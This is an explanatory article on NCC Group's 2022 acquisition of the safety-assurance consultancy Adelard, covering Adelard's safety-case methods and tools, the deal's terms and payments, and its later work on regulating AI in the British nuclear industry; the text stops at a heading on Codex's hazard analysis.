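# NCC Group's purchase of Adelard in 2022 and what followed

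## What Adelard did before the sale

On 21 April 2022 the cyber-security company NCC Group bought the business of Adelard for about £3m. Adelard was a small London partnership that judged whether computer systems were safe enough to use where a fault could kill people. The date of the sale comes from NCC Group's *Acquisition of Adelard LLP*. Any source that dates the sale to 2019 is wrong, because Adelard was still publishing as an independent partnership in February 2021.

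Robin Bloomfield, one of Adelard's founders, was a research officer at the Central Electricity Generating Board, then the electricity utility for England and Wales, from 1976 to 1987. He worked there on the control and safety systems of nuclear power stations. He has been with Adelard since 1987, according to City, University of London's *Professor Robin Bloomfield*. He also shared a professorial post at City with Peter Bishop, Adelard's chief scientist, but spent most of his time at the firm. Girlings, the solicitors who acted for Adelard in the sale, name Bloomfield and Sofia Guerra as its partners. Guerra led the firm's growth and pioneered the British approach to justifying digital devices in nuclear facilities, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Dr Sofia Guerra FREng*.

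Adelard sold consultancy, training and one main software product. *Security Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, 2019) lists its sectors as nuclear, rail, defence, aviation, finance and medicine. The firm also acted as an independent safety auditor in aviation, according to Adelard's *Sectors*. Its public-sector clients included the Civil Aviation Authority, for which it developed a model to judge the maturity of cyber-security in air traffic management, and the National Cyber Security Centre, with which it worked on software tools. In 2019 it began training managers and engineers from a major industrial hazards site, and more than 100 had completed the course by about the end of 2020.

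### Safety cases

Much of this work went into safety cases. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. For example, a vehicle that is safe on a fenced test track may not be safe among pedestrians. An assurance case is the same kind of argument for any important property, such as safety, security or reliability.

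In *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (1998), Bishop and Bloomfield used Canada's Darlington reactor to show how expensive a late or difficult safety case can be. Assessors spent around 50 person-years on the software that protected the reactor, probably more effort than the programmers had spent writing it. The delay to the reactor's start cost many millions of dollars in lost income. Bishop and Bloomfield recommended building the safety case alongside the system, from the first design options onwards, so that engineers can drop a design early if it would be too expensive to defend.

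An auditor can check that engineers followed the practices a standard requires, but it takes a further inference to conclude that the resulting system is safe. Bishop and Bloomfield classed compliance with standards as a qualitative argument, because the rules are only indirectly linked to the property that matters. The other kinds of argument they described included proofs that a program meets its specification and failure rates estimated from tests. *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, described an alternative to compliance in which the developer states claims about the system and defends them. The distinction matters most for new technology. In a report for Dstl, the British defence laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) found few standards for autonomous and machine-learning systems, most of them unproven in practice. A developer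 could comply with all of them and still have little reason to think a vehicle is safe.

NCC Group's main trade is security testing, in which a tester attacks a system or examines its code to find weaknesses that an intruder could use. Someone writing a safety case instead has to explain why all the credible causes of harm are under control, including many that involve no intruder, such as low sun dazzling a camera. The two kinds of work overlap where an attack could cause an accident. Adelard called the combined analysis security-informed safety and developed a public specification on it for connected vehicles, PAS 11281, published in 2018.

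### Claims, arguments and evidence

Adelard's notation for assurance cases is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is factual material such as a test report, and an argument explains why the evidence justifies the claim. No single test report can settle a claim as broad as "the system is adequately safe", so the writer keeps dividing it into sub-claims until the lowest-level ones are narrow enough for evidence to support or refute directly.

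Bishop and Bloomfield traced these ideas to SHIP, an EU-funded project, and to QUARC, part of a British nuclear safety research programme. City, University of London's *Reducing risk in computer-based systems by using a "claims, arguments evidence" framework* credits the university's Centre for Software Reliability. The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Bishop and Bloomfield worked at both Adelard and the centre.

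Later research limited the author to five kinds of step, called CAE blocks. Decomposition splits a claim into parts. Substitution replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent object, and concretion gives a vague term a precise meaning. The other two are calculation or proof, and evidence incorporation. Each step also needs a side claim stating why it is legitimate. If an author splits "the vehicle is safe" into one claim for each hazard, the side claim is that the list of hazards is complete, and this claim needs its own evidence.

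The Assurance and Safety Case Environment (ASCE) is Adelard's software for creating and maintaining assurance cases. It displays the argument as a diagram and tracks changes in the supporting documents, so users can see which parts of the argument a change affects. Bloomfield (2021) explained in a conference talk, *Assurance 2.0*, that colour coding marks the areas that need further work and that the program produces reports for assessors in Word or HTML. ASCE handles both CAE and the other main notation, Goal Structuring Notation. According to Adelard, whose figures City, University of London repeated, more than 300 organisations used ASCE and at least half of them used CAE.

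An assurance case can be neatly diagrammed and still contain a bad argument. Adelard's main guard against this is the defeater, a stated reason to doubt a claim or an argument in the case, which the author must answer or accept. Bloomfield described the search for defeaters as "hazard analysis applied to arguments". A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, while an undercutting defeater only removes the grounds for believing it. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) illustrates undercutting with a test oracle, the means by which testers decide whether a program's output is correct. If engineers validated the oracle against the previous version of the software and the requirements have since changed, the validation gives no information about the changed requirements, although the oracle may still be good.

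### A worked example: a camera and its monitor

The 2021 report for Dstl contains templates, which are partly built safety cases for engineers to adapt. One system Bloomfield and colleagues had in mind was a driverless vehicle carrying equipment over roads and grass. Such a vehicle may recognise objects with a camera and a machine-learning program. The program learns its behaviour from training data, so engineers usually cannot trace a requirement to the part of the program that meets it. The template therefore adds a simpler safety monitor around the sensor, which checks for signs of trouble and takes a cautious action if it finds any.

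Traffic lights, the source of many of the report's figures, show how the pieces fit together. Take the claim that the vehicle detects all red lights from further away than its stopping distance. Under the monitor template, a claim like this rests on three sub-claims:

- The sensor recognises traffic lights well enough.
- Guards inside the monitor notice when the sensor is failing or is outside the conditions it can handle.
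- A recovery action then brings the vehicle back to a safe state in time.

The side claim is that the sensor, the guards and the recovery action together deliver the required property. Bloomfield and colleagues thought the structure was unremarkable and the real difficulty was justifying that claim.

Evidence about the sensor comes from trials. YOLOv3, a program that finds objects in images, found at least 87% of traffic lights (its recall), and at least 85% of its detections were correct (its precision). A miss in one image need not be dangerous, because the camera records the same light repeatedly as the vehicle approaches. One detection system found all the red lights in its test data within 1.6 seconds, at a distance of at least 80 metres. These results apply to the vehicle's route only if the lights there resemble those in the data, which is a further claim to defend.

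The guard could combine satellite positioning (GPS) with a map. When the map shows a light ahead and the camera reports none, the guard limits the vehicle's speed. Evidence for the guard would include design documents, test reports and proof that the map is up to date. Bloomfield and colleagues kept machine learning out of the guards in their example because the case needs more confidence in the guards than in the sensor, and because engineers know how to check conventional software. The guards still need careful tuning, since one that intervenes too readily could itself make the wider system unsafe.

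Adelard held workshops at which outside experts looked for defeaters. One defeater on the resulting list is that the sensor and the guard may not be independent. Both might rely on the same GPS signal or perform poorly in the same situations. This undercuts the claim that the vehicle detects every red light. The claim may still be true, but the case no longer gives good grounds for it. In another of the report's examples, two cameras each detect 85% of vehicles. If they fail independently, both miss a given vehicle with probability 0.15 × 0.15, or about 2%. If they always fail on the same vehicles, the probability is 15%.

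The author replies by giving the guard a different type of input and running it on a separate computer. If some dependence remains, the author has to justify an estimate of its level and allow for it when assessing confidence. Once evidence supports the reply, the defeater on the diagram becomes an ordinary claim. Often the reply only reduces the doubt, and the author can then narrow the top claim, for instance by letting the vehicle drive itself only in one city where the map of traffic lights is reliable.

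### Research on machine learning up to 2021

The templates drew on an earlier project on autonomous road vehicles, TIGARS (Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS). Adelard's partners were City, Nagoya University, Kanagawa University and the WITZ Corporation. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme, run by the Lloyd's Register Foundation and the University of York, partly funded the project, and the UK Department for Transport gave further support. Adelard's authors were Bloomfield, Gareth Fletcher, Heidy Khlaaf and Philippa Ryan, who also wrote the Dstl report with Luke Hinde.

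Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *TIGARS*, recommended that developers plan their assurance strategy as part of the design. They favoured safety monitors and diverse components, but warned against assuming that different components fail independently. They also examined formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check software. Much of this work on neural networks dealt with pointwise robustness, which measures whether a classifier keeps its answer when an input changes slightly. Bloomfield and colleagues argued that this does not support a claim that the whole vehicle is robust. They thought that some vision programs might be impossible to verify against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety. The project called for new safety specifications and proof techniques but did not produce them. Existing analysis tools could build some confidence in the conventional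 code around the learned model, but tools with a formal basis did not yet exist for Python, the language of much of that code.

Assurance 2.0 was a more general proposal, a stricter way of building assurance cases that Bloomfield published in 2020 with John Rushby of the research institute SRI International. Bloomfield and Rushby had seen that existing assurance cases worked poorly for autonomous systems that use machine learning, and that many developers thought assurance held back innovation. They proposed more rigour, reasoning that precise arguments show developers early what they have to establish. Each step should be deductive where possible, so that the sub-claims, if true, guarantee the claim above them, and the author should mark any gap. The finished case should be indefeasible, meaning that its authors have searched thoroughly for doubts and no credible doubt remains that would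 change the conclusion. A separate team can help with this search by building a countercase, which argues that the main claim is false.

Bloomfield and Rushby also asked whether evidence can tell a true claim from a false one. They suggested a measure from the philosophy of science, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

Here P(e | c) is the probability of seeing evidence *e* if claim *c* is true, and P(e | not c) is the probability if the claim is false. With the sample values in Bloomfield's talk, evidence with a probability of 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false scores 0.90, but the score falls to 0.23 if the second probability rises to 0.6. A test that most bad systems would also pass therefore counts for little. In most cases Bloomfield and Rushby preferred rough ratings such as "low" and "high" to numbers.

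Bloomfield and Rushby did not settle how to calculate confidence in a whole case. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway had examined 12 published methods and shown, by altering the methods' original examples, that every one could give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby replied that their stricter arguments allow a simpler rule. When every step is deductive and the claims are independent, confidence in the top claim is the product of the confidence in each claim that rests directly on evidence. Twenty such claims, each held with 95% confidence, give only about 36% confidence in the top claim (0.95²⁰). Claims that depend on one another need a more elaborate probability model, and Bloomfield and Rushby conceded that experts can seldom supply all the probabilities it requires. By February 2021 Bloomfield doubted that any single assessment could capture confidence, and he proposed looking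 separately at the positive argument, the treatment of doubts and the risk that remains.

In the Dstl report, which Adelard finished that same month, Bloomfield and colleagues likewise called the calculation of confidence "very much a research topic". Their templates left out much of the human operator's role and most of the software platforms on which machine learning runs, and nobody had yet applied them in full to a specific vehicle. The available evidence also didn't match the claims it had to support, because machine-learning researchers report precision and recall on collections of images, whereas a safety case needs a rate of dangerous failures on the road. In one of the report's examples, which Bloomfield and colleagues called rather speculative, human drivers had to take over a vehicle 110 times in 1.4 million miles. That record might support a claim, with 95% confidence, of at most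 89 crashes per million miles. The rate for conventional vehicles in the United States was about two.

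## The sale of April 2022 and the reasons given for it

NCC Group grew out of the National Computing Centre, a British body dating from the 1960s, and became a separate business through a management buyout in 1999. According to its *Our History*, it began with software escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of a supplier's source code so that customers can keep a program running if the supplier fails. It then expanded into security testing and bought about 20 other businesses before Adelard. By May 2022 it had about 2,300 staff in 12 countries, according to its *Appointment of new Chief Executive Officer* (2022). Its cyber-security division, then called Assurance, sold security testing, advice and monitoring rather than assurance cases.

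### What NCC bought

NCC Group's *Annual report and accounts for the year ended 31 May 2022* (2022) dates the purchase to 20 April 2022, one day earlier than the date on the company's website, though the difference has no effect on the accounts. The report also refers to shareholder approval on that day, although a company listed in London did not normally need a shareholder vote for so small a purchase. NCC may have reused the sentence, because the report has the same wording for the much larger 2021 purchase of IPM, an escrow business, from the American company Iron Mountain.

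NCC bought "substantially all of the assets" of Adelard LLP, but not the partnership itself. A limited liability partnership (LLP) is a legal person distinct from its partners, with its own contracts and debts. A buyer of the whole LLP takes these on, including any claims over past advice, while a buyer of assets takes only what the two sides agree. Because NCC bought only assets, its list of subsidiaries at 31 May 2022 contains no Adelard company.

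This form of sale made the customers' consent important, because a contract between Adelard LLP and a customer does not pass to NCC automatically when NCC buys the business. The usual solution is novation, which any customer can refuse. In a novation, the customer, the seller and the buyer agree to replace the old contract with a new one that puts the buyer in the seller's place.

When a business is sold as a going concern, British law normally moves its employees to the buyer on their existing terms, although an employee may object and leave. Partners in an LLP are not usually its employees, so Robin Bloomfield and Sofia Guerra probably needed new agreements. Both accepted senior positions at NCC, according to Girlings, whose team on the sale included specialists in employment and commercial property.

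### The price and the later payments

The price was £3m, subject to adjustment if the business came with more or less working capital than normal. NCC paid £1.0m in cash and recorded £1.9m as contingent consideration, which a buyer pays only if agreed conditions are met after the sale. The conditions concerned revenue in the year to 31 May 2023 and the novation of contracts. NCC did not state the revenue target in its accounts. The two sums add up to £2.9m rather than £3m, probably because of rounding and because NCC discounted the later payments to their value at the time of the sale.

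NCC provisionally divided the price as follows:

| Item | £m |
|---|---|
| Intangible assets | 1.3 |
| Right to use leased property or equipment | 0.2 |
| Money owed by customers and others | 0.9 |
| Current liabilities | −0.5 |
| **Net identifiable assets** | **1.9** |
| Goodwill | 1.1 |
| **Total** | **3.0** |

Goodwill is what remains of the price after the buyer has valued everything it can identify separately. It includes the staff's skills, because accounting rules do not let a buyer list a workforce as an asset.

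The intangible assets appear to consist entirely of software. A table in NCC Group's *Preliminary unaudited results for the year ended 31 May 2023* (2023) lists £2.5m of software acquired through purchases of businesses in the previous year. IPM accounted for £1.2m of this, which leaves £1.3m, the same amount recorded for Adelard's intangible assets. The £91.4m of customer relationships in the same table all came from IPM. NCC therefore seems to have attributed more than two-fifths of Adelard's price to software, presumably the ASCE program, and none to customer relationships.

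Adelard was a very small purchase for NCC. It cost about three and a half days of NCC's revenue, which was £314.8m in the year to May 2022. IPM cost £152.0m, about 50 times as much, and NCC spent £8.5m on advisers and other direct costs of that deal.

The two deals also handled the risk of losing customers differently. NCC paid for IPM in full, and Iron Mountain agreed to repay some of the money if certain customers left because of the change of owner. With Adelard, NCC held back about two-thirds of the price. In December 2022, NCC accepted similar terms as the seller of its DDI business, with £3.8m of the £5.8m price depending on the novation of customer contracts.

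Adelard's sellers seem to have received the whole sum. NCC Group paid them £1.0m after the novation of contracts in the six months to November 2022, so enough customers must have agreed to the transfer. NCC still listed £1.0m as payable on 31 May 2023, when the year used for the revenue condition ended. It paid this during the next six months, according to half-year results from NCC Group (2024). In its results for the 12 months to May 2024, NCC Group (2024) described the payment as the final consideration for Adelard and showed nothing further owing. The three payments total £3.0m, which suggests that the business met its revenue target, although NCC may have settled the matter on other terms.

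Whether or not Adelard's business met the target, its new owner had a bad year. NCC's revenue rose to £335.1m in the year to May 2023, but it made a pre-tax loss of £4.3m, after a profit of £31.0m the year before. Cyber-security revenue grew by 18% in the first half and fell by 7% in the second, when North American revenue dropped by a fifth. The chairman, Chris Stone, explained in NCC Group's *Annual report and accounts for the year ended 31 May 2023* (2023) that its large customers on the American West Coast had all paused projects while they cut their own costs. NCC wrote off £12.8m of goodwill in its North American and Danish businesses and cut about 7% of its worldwide workforce in March and April 2023.

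NCC Group's market announcement of 9 May 2022 reported the purchase of Adelard but was mainly about the departure of the company's chief executive, Adam Palser. Mike Maddison, who succeeded him in July and launched a new strategy in February 2023, had to make his predecessor's purchase profitable.

### NCC's reasons

NCC gave five reasons for buying IPM, including an expected rise in earnings per share. It explained the purchase of Adelard in a few sentences and published no forecast of what the business would earn. The fullest explanation is the website notice in which NCC Group announced the deal. The argument in it depends on three premises:

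- The market for protecting operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment in places such as power stations and factories, will grow.
- Safety and security need assessing together.
- Customers will buy both kinds of service from one firm.

NCC gave market growth as one reason for the purchase. It predicted that operational technology "will grow strongly over the next 10 years" but gave no figures. Its 2022 annual report included a forecast that budgets would rise by 10.1%, but this was for cyber security in general. The report's most relevant example is the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45% of the fuel delivered to the American East Coast. Criminals copied 100 gigabytes of data, infected the company's office network and demanded about $4.4m, and the company shut the pipeline down. The attack shows how much damage an intruder can do to an industrial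 business, but it is weaker evidence of demand for Adelard's skills, because the infection was in the office network, not the computers controlling the pipeline.

NCC continued to pursue this market, and in November 2024 it announced a partnership with Dragos, an industrial cyber-security company (NCC Group, 2024). In the announcement, NCC described attacks on operational technology as more common and complex than ever, though it was selling services in that market. NCC reports cyber-security revenue by region and type of service, with no separate figure for operational technology, so its published results cannot show whether the prediction came true for NCC.

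**Assessing safety and security together.** Adelard had argued for this long before the sale, under the name security-informed safety. An invented example shows why. Suppose that the controller in a chemical plant lets the pressure rise too high once every ten years on average. A separate shut-off system should then act, but fails to do so once in every 1,000 occasions. If the two systems fail independently, dangerous pressure goes unchecked about once in 10,000 years:

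0.1 per year × 0.001 = 0.0001 per year

If maintenance engineers can reach both systems over the same remote connection with the same password, an intruder who learns the password can disable the shut-off system and then raise the pressure. The two failure rates may still be accurate for accidental faults, but multiplying them no longer gives the risk of an accident, because the intruder can make both failures happen together. In Adelard's terms, the shared password is an undercutting defeater of the safety claim.

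Separate teams could easily miss this. A security tester might report the password as a routine weakness without knowing that the safety case depends on the two systems being separate. A safety engineer might have good data on faulty valves and sensors but not consider who knows the password.

Safety and security can also conflict. If the manufacturer of the shut-off system issues an update to close a security hole, a security specialist will want to install it within days, since intruders can study the update to find the hole. But the figure of one failure in 1,000 comes from tests and experience of the old software, and the new version may contain new faults. Installing the update at once weakens the evidence for safety, while waiting for new tests leaves the hole open. People who understand both problems might disconnect the remote link until the tests are complete, accepting slower maintenance.

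This is a good argument for having safety and security specialists share their findings and settle conflicts together, but it does not show that they need the same employer. Adelard had already worked on security as an independent firm. NCC gained a commercial advantage by acquiring its own safety specialists, but a plant's owner could get the same technical benefit by making two firms cooperate.

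NCC Group said it could now offer "a more complete range of services into safety critical systems", from the first assessment of a system to its continuing management. Some customers would probably want this, because a single supplier is easier to manage than two. NCC, which claimed more than 14,000 customers, could also introduce Adelard's staff to far more organisations than a small partnership could reach.

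The main difficulty is that Adelard had acted as an independent safety auditor, and an auditor's opinion is worth less if the auditor's employer also designed or runs part of the system. A customer that bought everything from NCC might therefore still need another firm to check the result. NCC could reduce the problem by keeping audit customers separate from its other customers, but it would then lose some of the sales the purchase was supposed to bring.

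There is little evidence on how customers responded. The final payment suggests that revenue held up in the first full year, but long-standing customers could have supplied all of it. NCC had similarly hoped that IPM's customers would also buy cyber-security services. By February 2023 it was reviewing the future of its escrow business, which it sold in 2026. That counts only slightly against the idea, since a company can have many reasons to sell a profitable division.

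### The sellers' reasons

Bloomfield and Guerra were looking for a buyer. Azets, their financial adviser on the sale, introduced them to NCC and managed the transaction. Bloomfield thanked Azets director David Ellis for guiding the partners through the whole process, starting with "finding a suitable buyer", so the sale probably did not begin with an unexpected offer from NCC.

Neither partner explained why they wanted to sell in the statements their advisers issued. Succession is one plausible reason, since Bloomfield had been with Adelard for 35 years and a two-person partnership has to find someone to take over from the partners or buy them out. They may also have wanted the firm to grow faster than a small partnership could afford. Ellis called NCC the ideal partner "to continue the success of Adelard", but a seller's adviser can be expected to praise the buyer. The terms suggest the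 partners were confident in the business, because they agreed to wait for most of the money and to risk losing some of it if customers left or revenue fell.

### Whether AI was a reason

Neither side mentioned AI when explaining the sale. It does not appear in NCC's website notice, the market announcement, the annual report's passages on Adelard or the two advisers' accounts, although Adelard had by then published several years of research on machine learning. Elsewhere in the annual report, an outside analyst discussed using machine learning to simulate cyber attacks but did not connect it with Adelard.

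The sale took place seven months before the release of ChatGPT, when investors were much less interested in AI. By September 2023, when NCC Group reported its annual results, Maddison was telling investors that AI and quantum computing could transform the security industry. NCC may have valued Adelard's machine-learning research in 2022 without saying so, but it cannot have paid much for it. Any value it placed on the research was part of the £1.1m of goodwill, along with the staff's expertise in nuclear power, aviation and other fields, unless some of it was attributed to the software.

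## What became of the Adelard name, tool and work

After the purchase, NCC Group kept the Adelard name and continued to develop Adelard's tool, ASCE. Adelard also continued its nuclear work, including research on AI for the British nuclear regulator.

### The name

Adelard still has its own website, where it calls itself "part of NCC Group", whereas NCC renamed FortConsult, a Danish security company it had bought earlier. Adelard also runs its own quality management system, which covers consultancy, research, training and software development, according to its *About Us* page. Its reports carry the Adelard logo and continue the document numbering from when it was a partnership, though NCC owns the copyright.

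The name was probably worth keeping because nuclear operators and regulators had known Adelard for decades.

### ASCE after the sale

ASCE stayed on the market under NCC. Version 5.1 came out in October 2022, less than six months after the sale, so Adelard had probably done much of the work beforehand. It supported the latest edition of Goal Structuring Notation and added features for Assurance 2.0. In August 2024 Adelard published an interface that lets customers write their own extensions. Adelard calls ASCE the most widely adopted commercial program of its kind, without giving sales figures.

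Most assurance-case software checks only the structure of a case, so a reviewer has to read every sentence to find out whether the claims contradict one another. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes an addition to ASCE that automates part of this reading. Bloomfield, Rushby and Adelard's Robert Stroud were among the co-authors. The paper's main example is ArduCopter, open-source software that flies small drones.

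A person writing a case first breaks each statement into an object, a property and an environment. In "ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment", the object is the software and the property is fitness for purpose. They can type these into ASCE or have a large language model extract them from the sentence, although Murugesan and colleagues described the model's help as limited. ASCE then converts the case into a logic program, in which each piece of evidence is a fact and each argument is a rule that a claim holds if its sub-claims hold and no defeater stands against it.

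A reasoning program called s(CASP) then tries to prove the top claim. It looks for a rule that would establish the claim, then does the same for each sub-claim until it reaches the evidence. If it succeeds, it displays the chain of reasoning. If it fails, the user can ask it to prove the opposite, and it lists what blocked the proof, such as an unanswered defeater.

Authors can also add their own rules. One rule for ArduCopter required the case to establish that the software meets its intent, is correct and is innocuous. If the case doesn't establish that the software is innocuous, s(CASP) identifies the gap. Another rule required every assessment to be complete, and s(CASP) found a security assessment that the case did not record as finished. A third type of rule lists conflicting properties, so a case cannot describe the same software as having both no vulnerabilities and residual security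 risks.

The program takes the evidence as true. It would accept a case built on faulty test results, and it would miss a contradiction between two properties if nobody had written a rule that they conflict. It can save reviewers some routine checking, but they still have to judge the engineering. Murugesan and colleagues reported positive feedback from people who write and assess cases in aviation and nuclear power, but no measurements of the errors caught or the time saved.

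DARPA, the American defence research agency, paid for the project. The contract number dates from the 2020 fiscal year, so NCC probably inherited the work when it bought Adelard.

### Safety cases for high-rise housing

Adelard was newer to housing, but its work there also began before the sale. After the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, a government review led by Judith Hackitt recommended safety cases for high-rise residential buildings. In May 2021 Adelard announced that it was helping Clarion Housing Group develop a safety-case programme in response. The Building Safety Act became law on 28 April 2022, a week after NCC bought Adelard. The new Building Safety Regulator later gave those responsible for high-rise blocks until April 2024 to have safety cases in place.

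The argument in a high-rise building's safety case has the same form as one for a reactor, but the main hazards are fire and structural failure, and the evidence comes from sources such as building inspections. Adelard helped the housing association Gentoo develop a pilot safety case for one of its high-rise buildings. It also taught Gentoo's staff to write their own cases and let them evaluate its ASCE software. Such training limits how much consultancy Adelard can sell to each landlord, but it may bring in new users of the software.

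Adelard held a forum for building-safety professionals in February 2024 and two webinars later that year. The second webinar, in September, was its last housing announcement up to May 2026, though its nuclear announcements continued. Demand for the housing work may have peaked around the legal deadline.

### Nuclear work

Adelard continued to work for nuclear operators and regulators in Britain and the United States. It helped the energy company EDF build confidence in the software of industrial control systems by using static analysis, in which a program examines code without running it. In March 2024 Adelard held a workshop for the American nuclear industry as part of research sponsored by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The aim was to develop a framework for using assurance cases for digital control systems, and Adelard suggested building it on results from the DARPA programme.

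Adelard's research on AI for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also began before the sale. In a 2021 report, the company found that ONR's safety principles were sound, but the guidance on applying them would need interpretation for machine learning. The report included a first "route map" for regulating the technology.

In 2023 ONR and the Environment Agency piloted a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and companies worked through two possible uses of AI in the nuclear industry. The government contributed £170,950. The Control and Instrumentation Nuclear Innovation Forum, an industry research group, paid Adelard to write mock safety, security and environment cases, according to ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023). One recommendation was that anyone moving an AI system to a new operation should assume its existing training data is no longer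 adequate.

### The 2026 reports on AI

Adelard finished two more reports for ONR on 4 March 2026, about 11 months after the first draft. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) is about the difficulty of justifying AI in nuclear operations. *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) proposes a programme of research and regulation. Nick Chozos, Luke Emmet, Gareth Fletcher and Luke Hinde wrote both reports. Fletcher and Hinde had also worked on the 2021 report for Dstl.

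Adelard concluded that developers cannot currently show an AI component to be as reliable as conventional software. Engineers normally check a program against a specification of what it should do, but they tend to use AI for tasks that nobody can specify completely. If they could state the right output for every input, they could probably write an ordinary program instead. Testing does little to make up for the lack of a complete specification, because an AI model may fail on an input that lies between two it handled correctly. Retraining the model to correct one error can also change its behaviour on other inputs, so engineers have to repeat the tests.

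This causes trouble for British nuclear regulation. To justify a computer-based safety system, a nuclear operator has to show that the developers followed good practice at every stage, and an independent assessment has to confirm that the finished system is fit for purpose. AI developers have few settled practices to follow, and independent assessors can do little with a trained model except test it from the outside.

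Adelard therefore recommended justifying the whole system that the AI is part of. It called this an AI-modulated system, meaning people and technology working together, with AI influencing the system's behaviour. For example, if a model predicts when a cooling pump will need replacing, the system includes the sensors on the pump, the training data, the engineer who reads the prediction and the procedure for checking it. Adelard avoided the more common term "AI-enabled" because it implies that the AI is beneficial.

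An operator could defend such a system by showing that a failure of the AI would be harmless, or that other equipment or people would prevent any harm. It could also argue that the AI removes more serious risks than it introduces, for instance by sparing workers exposure to radiation. In every case, British regulation requires the operator to reduce the remaining risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The operator would also need to show that the AI does something useful, because even a random number generator might be harmless if its outputs were tightly limited.

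Adelard again favoured monitors like those in its templates for Dstl, but stressed their limits. A monitor may be unable to detect when a camera image falls outside the conditions for which engineers designed the AI. The confidence score that some models attach to an answer is not a reliable estimate of the probability that the answer is right. Human supervision works only if the supervisor can recognise a failure and has time to act. Otherwise, Adelard warned, the supervisor may serve mainly as a "liability sink", someone to blame for errors they could not have caught.

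**Autonomy and risk.** Adelard distinguished four levels of autonomy and gave each a relative risk:

| Level | What the AI does | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Informs operators without suggesting an action | Low |
| Advice | Suggests actions that a person must accept | Low |
| Limited control | Takes simple actions within set limits; a person can intervene | Medium |
| Full autonomy | Plans complex actions across several systems with little oversight | High |

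These ratings do not measure the risk of a particular system. An advisory program could still be very dangerous if it misled operators during a critical operation. Adelard therefore added a second scale, based on how much a failure would affect the plant's safety functions and whether anyone would notice it:

| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
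| **Detectable failures** | Low | Low | Medium |
| **Undetectable failures** | Low | Medium | High |

A failure is detectable if a conventional monitor would easily catch it or if it would be obvious to a person. An undetectable failure might be a plausible but wrong answer that nobody questions until other equipment is affected. The model leaves out how often failures occur, because Adelard thought this might be too hard to estimate for AI. The model is therefore useful for deciding which systems need the most scrutiny, but not for showing that a system is safe enough to use.

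**The route map.** Adelard proposed introducing AI in four stages, starting with the least critical uses:

- Systems with minimal safety risk, such as programs that predict when parts need maintenance.
- Safety-related systems that other equipment can keep within safe limits, such as an AI shutdown function with a conventional backup.
- Safety-related systems that are harder to monitor but have tolerable failures, such as a neural network whose decisions a simpler model can veto.
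- Safety-critical systems under tight restrictions, where the reduction in risk justifies using AI.

The research would run in three overlapping phases. In the first, lasting one to two years, ONR and the industry would identify gaps and begin developing a regulatory framework. In the second, from years one to five, ONR would update its principles and accept the first AI systems for less demanding uses. In the third, from years three to ten, operators might be able to justify AI in control rooms. Adelard judged that the industry was still early in the first phase nearly five years after the original route map. It expected the pace to depend on how much the industry wanted AI and how quickly the research could be done.

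Adelard also recommended considering a more detailed use of claims, arguments and evidence to replace the current two-part justification. The difficulties it described partly support this, but Adelard sells software and training for that method, so it would benefit if ONR agreed. The reports are a contractor's advice and do not commit ONR to any new rules.

### Large language models

Adelard's published work on large language models is mostly about using them safely in other systems. In the ONR reports, it suggested that the first, low-risk uses could include a chat program for operators or designers, which might help to write or analyse safety documents. Its main concern was convincing but false output, which it considered generally impossible to eliminate from language models, so the surrounding system has to detect and correct it. It also questioned whether a model's written "chain of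 thought" reveals the reasons for its answer or only provides a record that people can trace.

Stroud (2026) gave a talk on 6 May, *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future*, whose topics included generative AI applications and AI safety cases. Adelard also offers a course on assuring AI in high-integrity systems, taught by Chozos, now its lead for AI and human factors. The clients and funders of the AI-related projects described here were regulators, a nuclear industry forum and DARPA, none of which is a commercial developer of AI models.

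### NCC Group in 2026

On 29 May 2026 NCC completed the sale of Escode, its software escrow business, leaving it with its cyber-security business, which includes Adelard. NCC's review of the future of the cyber-security business ended on 11 June with the company still listed on the stock market. NCC changed its chief executive on 27 October.

NCC's published accounts give little indication of how Adelard has performed, because they do not show its sales and profits separately.

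## Who left Adelard, when and for where

Heidy Khlaaf, the best known of Adelard's former staff, was at OpenAI by late 2020, more than a year before the sale. Sofia Guerra moved to NCC with the business and founded her own company in 2025. The later careers of Robin Bloomfield and Philippa Ryan are harder to establish.

### Heidy Khlaaf's career

Khlaaf took her doctorate at University College London, where she developed automatic ways to check how software behaves over time. By 2018 she was a research consultant at Adelard, as she described herself for her conference talk *Standards We Love (for assuring and verifying safety-critical systems)*. She had the same job title in 2019, according to USENIX's *Heidy Khlaaf*, and Adelard called her a senior consultant in April 2020.

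From late 2020 to mid-2021 she was a senior systems safety engineer at OpenAI, according to the AI Now Institute's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money*. She therefore left Adelard between April and the end of 2020. Her name is on the report Adelard finished for Dstl in February 2021, but drafts go back to August 2020, so she could have done her work on it before leaving.

She may then have worked for Zipline, which delivers goods by drone. upcarta's *Dr Heidy Khlaaf (هايدي خلاف)* reproduces her social-media profile, which lists Zipline, OpenAI, Adelard and Microsoft Research as former employers. If the list starts with the most recent, she was at Zipline after OpenAI and before the security company Trail of Bits, her employer when she wrote the profile. She gave no dates or job title for Zipline.

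At Trail of Bits she was engineering director of the AI assurance team. She led cyber-security evaluations for the launch of the UK AI Safety Institute and announced LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some graphics chips that let one program read data left behind by another. In 2024 she joined the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large AI companies, where she is chief AI scientist.

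### The hazard analysis of Codex

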